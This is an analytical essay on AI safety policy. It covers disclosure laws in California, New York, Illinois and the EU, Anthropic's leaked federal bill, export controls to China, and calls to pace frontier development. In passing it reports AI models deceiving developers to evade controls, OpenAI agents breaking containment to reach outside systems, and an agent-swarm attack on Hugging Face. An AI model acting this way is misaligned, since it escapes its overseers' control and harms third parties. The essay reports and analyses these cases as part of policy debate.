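But disclosures can be too vague to compare. A company could truthfully write that it "uses interpretability to assess models before release" whether it had tested one probe for an afternoon or audited a model for two months. Unless companies reported detection and false-alarm rates, readers couldn't tell whose scans were better. Amodei's 2027 goal doesn't specify these rates either.

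Even precise disclosures are useful only if readers can judge them. Interpretability is a small field, and some of its best-qualified researchers work for the companies they would be judging. Less expert readers may wrongly think worse of a developer that examines its models closely, because it will find more alarming things than one that barely looks. For example, Anthropic drew headlines about Claude Sonnet 4.5 knowing when it was being tested because the company had checked for this and disclosed what it found.

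A disclosure law can punish a company for publishing nothing or for lying, but a company that honestly describes poor safety work has complied. Only pressure from customers, staff or the public can then make it improve.

### Four sets of rules

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 implements their recommendations and takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

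California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they must also publish transparency reports and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report safety violations. Violations of the law can bring civil penalties.

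Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, three months before Amodei's essay, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*, and later added the duty to publish safety frameworks. Amodei says that Anthropic played "a key role" in the law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. If so, the company's lobbying deserves more credit for the law than two sentences in an essay about interpretability do.

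Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how much freedom the law leaves companies. In the essay, Amodei had proposed that companies disclose their Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs). Anthropic instead wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its RSP as a voluntary policy. Calvin complained that the compliance document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

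New York's RAISE Act originally went further by requiring audits. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state removed that requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The amended act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follow the same basic template as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares all three.

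Illinois restored the audit requirement. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to check their compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This makes false disclosures riskier, but the auditors check a company against its own standards, so a company that promised to run one probe and ran it could pass.

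These state laws apply to developers whose models people in the state can use, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out, so they cover almost every major developer in the world. In 2026, only a handful of models had passed the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and to send regulators a report on each model. The public may see only summaries. Regulators are a more expert audience than the readers of a company's website, but this arrangement makes it harder for customers and rival companies to compare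 developers, and Amodei's "race to the top" depends on those comparisons.

None of the four requires companies to disclose their interpretability work. A developer that relies on interpretability to assess a catastrophic risk would probably have to describe it, but one that does no such work doesn't have to say so. The European code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but gives companies considerable freedom to choose the methods. Three American states have enacted Amodei's general idea of transparency about safety practices, but without the interpretability disclosure his essay proposed.

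### Support, opposition and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred a federal law, but said that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of separate state ones. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed the prospect of harmonised rules. Meta called the law a positive step.

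The companies split more clearly over the European code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, though Google warned that European rules could slow AI development there. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and duties that it said went beyond the AI Act.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315 in Illinois. OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill that would have let AI companies avoid liability for catastrophes. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, later said that its blanket support for that bill was an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. Google and Meta have belonged to the first two, though members don't always share a trade group's position.

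An analysis from Fudan University quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic helped pass New York's law and those in California and Illinois. The analysis suggests that he was also advertising to investors the company's head start in compliance.

Others have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in November 2025 that the company was scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation the month before, blaming Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said harmed start-ups. Sacks has also dismissed government approval of AI models as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

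Anthropic replied that SB 53 exempts small companies, since its main duties apply only to those earning more than $500 million a year. This answers the concern about start-ups well, but it answers LeCun less well, because Meta is far above the limit. Still, the law only requires documents from Meta and doesn't stop it from publishing a model's parameters. LeCun's objection is stronger against rules that let a government withdraw a dangerous model, since nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

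### Beyond transparency

By 2026, Anthropic wanted requirements that grow with risk, which its Frontier Safety Roadmap called a "regulatory ladder." Existing models needed transparency and basic oversight, while more capable ones would need more rigorous outside testing. Regulation of the most advanced models might resemble that of nuclear energy or finance.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). In the accompanying policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) calls transparency alone "not sufficient for advanced AI".

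The framework addresses several weaknesses of a law that only requires disclosure. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. The public version should let readers reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, get access to the models and publish a review that includes any disagreements with the company. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

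It also adds consequences for weak practice. One option is an agency that could fine a developer or stop it from deploying further models if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic wasn't sure how much power such an agency should have, so it listed ways to limit it, such as making the agency go to court.

The developer obligations don't mention interpretability, although fourteen months earlier Amodei had singled it out as something companies should disclose. Companies would have to summarise their testing methods in system cards, including interpretability if they used it. They would also have 15 days to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Interpretability might be the only way to detect some of these cases, but the 15 days start when a company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company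 with poor interpretability tools might therefore never have to report such an incident.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of that proposal, mainly criticizes OpenAI for giving far more detail on preemption, by which federal law overrides state law, than on how to measure the risks. Amodei had also identified measurement as the obstacle in 2025, when he said that a law couldn't yet specify an interpretability test.

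Anthropic took a harder line on preemption. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had lobbied members of Congress in May 2025 to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In the June 2026 framework, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only in narrow areas, and only with rules at least as strong as the strongest measures the company was proposing.

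### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require safety frameworks, transparency reports and outside evaluation, and would let the government stop a dangerous model under strict conditions.

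The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. It would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure wouldn't work, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

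These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the critics compared the draft with what it would replace. Calvin argued that the draft would protect the public less than existing law does. In his reading, states could no longer suspend a model to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe, and the federal government could do so only after meeting an "absurdly high bar". thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected this and other reactions. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and so did not meet Anthropic's own test for overriding state law.

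The provisions on evaluators support Bores's point. The June framework suggested exploring licences, shared funding and random assignment for evaluators. The draft would only require evaluators to register, and would let a developer pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that, without licences, auditors would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding audit.

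Bullock was otherwise one of the draft's kinder critics. He called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had offered. He also thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. But he considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, which would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model.

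Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, attacked the draft from the other side, saying that its lower threshold for counting a model as "frontier" could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The June framework had used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but it exempted companies that earned no more than $500 million a year from AI and spent no more than $1 billion on AI research and development. If the draft kept that exemption, it would affect few start-ups.

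Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, took the draft as a sign of Anthropic's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". Bullock suggested a more charitable explanation, that Anthropic had weakened exactly the powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June. But a company that fears arbitrary orders also has a commercial interest in making them harder to issue, so the draft alone is not enough to tell which motive mattered more.

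### Anthropic's replies and the federal floor

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics on 18 October. thezvi reprinted his statement with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language so that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft went beyond earlier proposals in some ways, for instance by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which thezvi called "a big improvement".

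Cimino defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying that they came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define which risks a company must plan for and write about. In the draft, they are part of what the government must prove, along with imminent danger, before it can stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for deciding what belongs in a report may be too high for deciding when to intervene.

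The blocking power would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which, as thezvi notes, came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He adds that the attack "would not trigger anything" under these limits. That seems too strong because, according to Cimino, the draft requires a company to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

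In his own reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He listed actions the company had taken for safety at a commercial cost, including its work on SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. He also said that when he called in June for the government to have the power to block models, the idea was at or beyond the edge of acceptable opinion. These examples support his claim that Anthropic has taken political risks for regulation, but they don't address the narrower complaint that this draft was weaker than the company's own framework.

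Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline for rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a federal "floor" that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Amodei adopted the same principle on 30 November, in an essay proposing five elements of a federal law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that he asked for minimum federal requirements that states could exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Nineteen months earlier he had argued that a law should not yet require an "AI MRI", but he now wanted the law to require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties and to limit how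 fast companies develop new models.

Another of the five elements is independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). This could matter a good deal for interpretability. The June framework provided for evaluators to have access to a developer's most capable models but didn't specify whether that included the models' parameters and activations. With access to those, an evaluator could run interpretability tools independently and look for problems the company had missed, rather than having only the company's account of what it found inside a model. Anthropic gave itself until 15 December 2026 to publish a proposal on what access such evaluators need and who should pay them.

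## The proposal for export controls to buy time

Amodei proposed restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China to give interpretability researchers more time, which transparency rules would not do. He had long supported these export controls because he thinks democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. In the essay, he argues that they could also create a "security buffer" in which interpretability could catch up.

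### How the buffer is meant to work

The plan has four steps:

1. Export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, which slows them down.
2. The US and other democracies therefore approach powerful AI with a lead of one or two years.
3. They "spend" part of the lead by holding off on the most powerful systems while interpretability improves.
4. They still reach powerful AI before China, because they kept the rest of the lead.

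Each step depends on the one before it. If China gets enough chips despite the controls, or manages without them, democracies have no lead, and Amodei expects the US and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, when geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". If democracies have a lead but don't use any of it to slow down, researchers gain no extra time. If democracies use all of it, they no longer reach powerful AI first.

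His own dates leave a gap of 3 to 9 years between the arrival of powerful AI and a reliable "MRI for AI". If *G* is that gap, *L* is the lead over China and *d* is how long democracies hold off, then

$$\text{remaining gap}=G-d,\qquad d<L$$

Using half of a one-year lead would cut a three-year gap to two and a half years, and a nine-year gap to eight and a half. Using almost all of a two-year lead would still leave a gap of one to seven years.

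Amodei could still value the extra time, because he thinks that partial progress helps and that interpretability had come a long way in the past year. He goes further and writes that even a one- or two-year lead could decide whether an "AI MRI" essentially works in time. That is possible only if the gap between powerful AI and the MRI turns out smaller than his dates imply. If powerful AI arrived in 2029 and the MRI in 2030, a two-year lead would allow a one-year delay, which would close the gap and leave one year of the lead.

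### How big is the lead?

One way to estimate the lead is to start from chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at ten times China's, and reckons that this is worth one or two years. The reasoning is that the computing power behind the best models keeps multiplying, so a country with less of it reaches each level later. If it multiplies by *g* each year and one country has *R* times as much as the other, the delay in years is

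$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If *R* is 10 and growth is four- to fivefold a year, *t* is between 1.4 and 1.7 years. Amodei's "1- or 2-year lead" was therefore a reasonable guess at how much time a large advantage in chips might provide.

The lead observed in 2026 was shorter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November, in the second part of his essay on pacing AI development, that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The upper end of that estimate is the bottom of the range he had hoped for.

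ChinaTalk attributes the difference to how closely Chinese companies follow American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and pick up techniques from blog posts, gossip and spies. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind, which is within Amodei's range. If that's right, following closely has cut the American lead roughly in half, and chip controls alone can't restore it.

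The institute's cyber figure doesn't cover other abilities, such as scientific research, or any models that Chinese companies keep closed. It also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run at once, which is where a chip shortage would hurt China most. And it can't show how much of the gap export controls caused.

A lead in models may also matter less than Amodei assumes. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind America's and deploying them faster in robots, drones and factories. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination. He calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". But the buffer only has to make American leaders feel safe enough to slow down, and a lead they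 believe in could do that whether or not it would decide a war.

### Nvidia's chips and Washington's changes of mind

Amodei expected this lead only if the controls were "effective and well-enforced." The US government was tightening its rules when he wrote. In mid-April 2025, it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the company would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell there under earlier rules.

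The government then changed course. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That December, President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing H200 sales case by case. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, so American permission didn't guarantee that chips would reach Chinese data centres.

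If such sales cut America's advantage from tenfold to fivefold, the formula implies that the lead would shrink by roughly five or six months, almost as long as the whole lead ChinaTalk estimates.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure. He argues that they cost American companies sales and push Chinese customers towards domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which then improve faster. Huang has an interest in selling chips, but his argument is serious because a protected home market can help an industry grow. One reply is that China was already trying to match American chip production and, according to Astral Codex Ten, expects this to take about ten years. Amodei needs the controls to work only for the few years before powerful AI arrives. They could still create a buffer in the 2020s even if they help Huawei in the 2030s, though the US would then face a stronger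 competitor.

Others pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model seemed to show that a developer could do without huge numbers of chips. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei answers that DeepSeek made real innovations but followed an existing trend, in which the cost of a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Companies respond to falling costs by spending more on better models. On this view, chips remain just as important when training gets cheaper, because whoever has more of them gains more from each improvement in efficiency.

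OpenAI's position is less clear. thezvi writes in an aside in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI was ceasing to support export controls. He reports that Amodei counts his own support for the controls among the sacrifices Anthropic has made for its mission, along with refusing to sell to Chinese-based companies. Those choices do lose Anthropic sales, but the chip controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

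By November 2026 Amodei was asking Congress for tighter rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, lists the three bills he backed. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales to China, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. He had also called in September for stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If ChinaTalk's figures are right, that protection could matter as much as the chip controls.

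### Would anyone spend the lead?

The third step is the weakest, and Amodei partly admits this. In the 2025 essay he proposes using the lead, but in a footnote to the same sentence he doubts that even companies in democratic countries would slow down without compelling evidence of danger. He writes there that resisting the market is like "trying to stop a freight train with your toe".

Export controls help the US in its race with China, but they don't affect the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which can buy chips. In the November essay, Amodei describes American frontier labs as rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety work. A company that stopped for a year would fall behind its American rivals long before it fell behind China, so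 no company can use the country's lead over China alone.

In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But holding back a finished model is different from delaying the next one. Nathan Calvin, the critic from Encode, also points out that the 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control.

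ChinaTalk considers two ways to use the lead. One is for American companies to accept limits on computing power. They would lose ground, but less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. By the formula above, halving their computing power would set them back five or six months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

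The other way is to keep building models but release them later. Suppose following closely saves Chinese companies six months, and American labs hold each model back for an extra six. The Chinese companies would then learn from each model about six months later, so the real gap may barely change. Interpretability researchers would also get six more months with each model before the public used it. But a developer could still use the unreleased model to build its successor, so the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities.

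### From a buffer to "pacing"

Seventeen months after the footnote, Amodei called for the slowdown he had doubted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He had hoped interpretability would supply evidence strong enough to make a slowdown thinkable, and the attack did roughly that.

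Amodei now wants to slow development enough to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In 2025 he hoped for a lead of the same length, but proposed using only part of it. He also has a better account of what researchers would do with the time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly. This strengthens the case for gaining time late in development, when models most resemble the ones people are worried about.

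Interpretability plays a smaller part in the new plan. In 2025 it was the main reason for the buffer, although a footnote said that other safety techniques would benefit too. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, it was one of several uses for the time, along with better-run operations, alignment with human values, and more testing of models.

The plan also addresses who would use the lead. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could verify whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require government support, including an antitrust exemption. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

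The second step still relies on the 2025 reasoning. As Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, Amodei acknowledges that democracies can slow down together only as far as their lead over China allows. He therefore still wants the chip controls. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express columnist objects that Amodei asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims conflict less than they appear to, since a wider lead would give the US more room to slow down.

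The columnist's next, stronger point draws on a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. This outcome ends if the country behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe. Chip controls can slow the sprint, but they don't end it, because they don't make China want to stop. The columnist complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing, which might do more to change China's mind.

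A deal with China would also be hard to verify. Amodei models his "speed limit" on the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

### How rivals and governments answered

The heads of rival companies answered within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Admitting evaluators doesn't by itself slow a company down, and nobody had agreed to limit progress.

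Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. He said "whoever wins AI wins" and called fear of AI a "hoax", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Huang also disagreed with a slowdown, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. This opposition complicates Amodei's argument for a buffer. He expected a lead to give democracies room to slow down, but Trump, who also thinks America is ahead, treats the lead as something to protect.

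Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Beijing also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut the country out of global governance. This reaction was predictable, because the offer of cooperation came with tighter chip controls.

Some domestic critics distrusted Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei similarly wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

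### Anthropic speeds up

On 5 November 2026, less than eight weeks after the call to slow down, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR compared the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff interviews, the scores of unreleased models, and information about training runs and computing power.

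Anthropic's own index of benchmark results has improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant rather than handing it whole projects. In informal Slack polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

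The finding could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't judge, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

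The acceleration reduces the benefit of a buffer. If the pace doubles, progress that took two years at the earlier pace takes one, which cancels out a one-year buffer. Across METR's range, the same progress takes between 8 and 18 months. AI may also be speeding up interpretability research, but METR measured only capabilities. Most of the acceleration came before Amodei's September essay, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice.

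METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Six weeks

Anthropic's first measurable slowdown came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the start had moved from November to January 2027 and could slip further if the company wasn't satisfied with its safety and security work. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to that work and was moving more than 100 others. It said the delay was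 meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. It didn't give interpretability as a reason, though interpretability may help with alignment.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race this close. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead but only about 4 per cent of a three-year gap. Any delay that one company can accept is likely to be small compared with the time interpretability needs.

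In the S-1 it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside the company would know that the delay had happened, since only Anthropic had seen the original date. The blog accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, but it objects that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough to resume.

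Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a new model before the company uses it to build the next one.

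The longer period would matter at Anthropic's current speed. The company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' account of the METR report. If each had counted as a large enough advance, a 90-day wait would probably have kept the July model out of capability research until after the third model was trained. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic could have used the July model to help build the other two.
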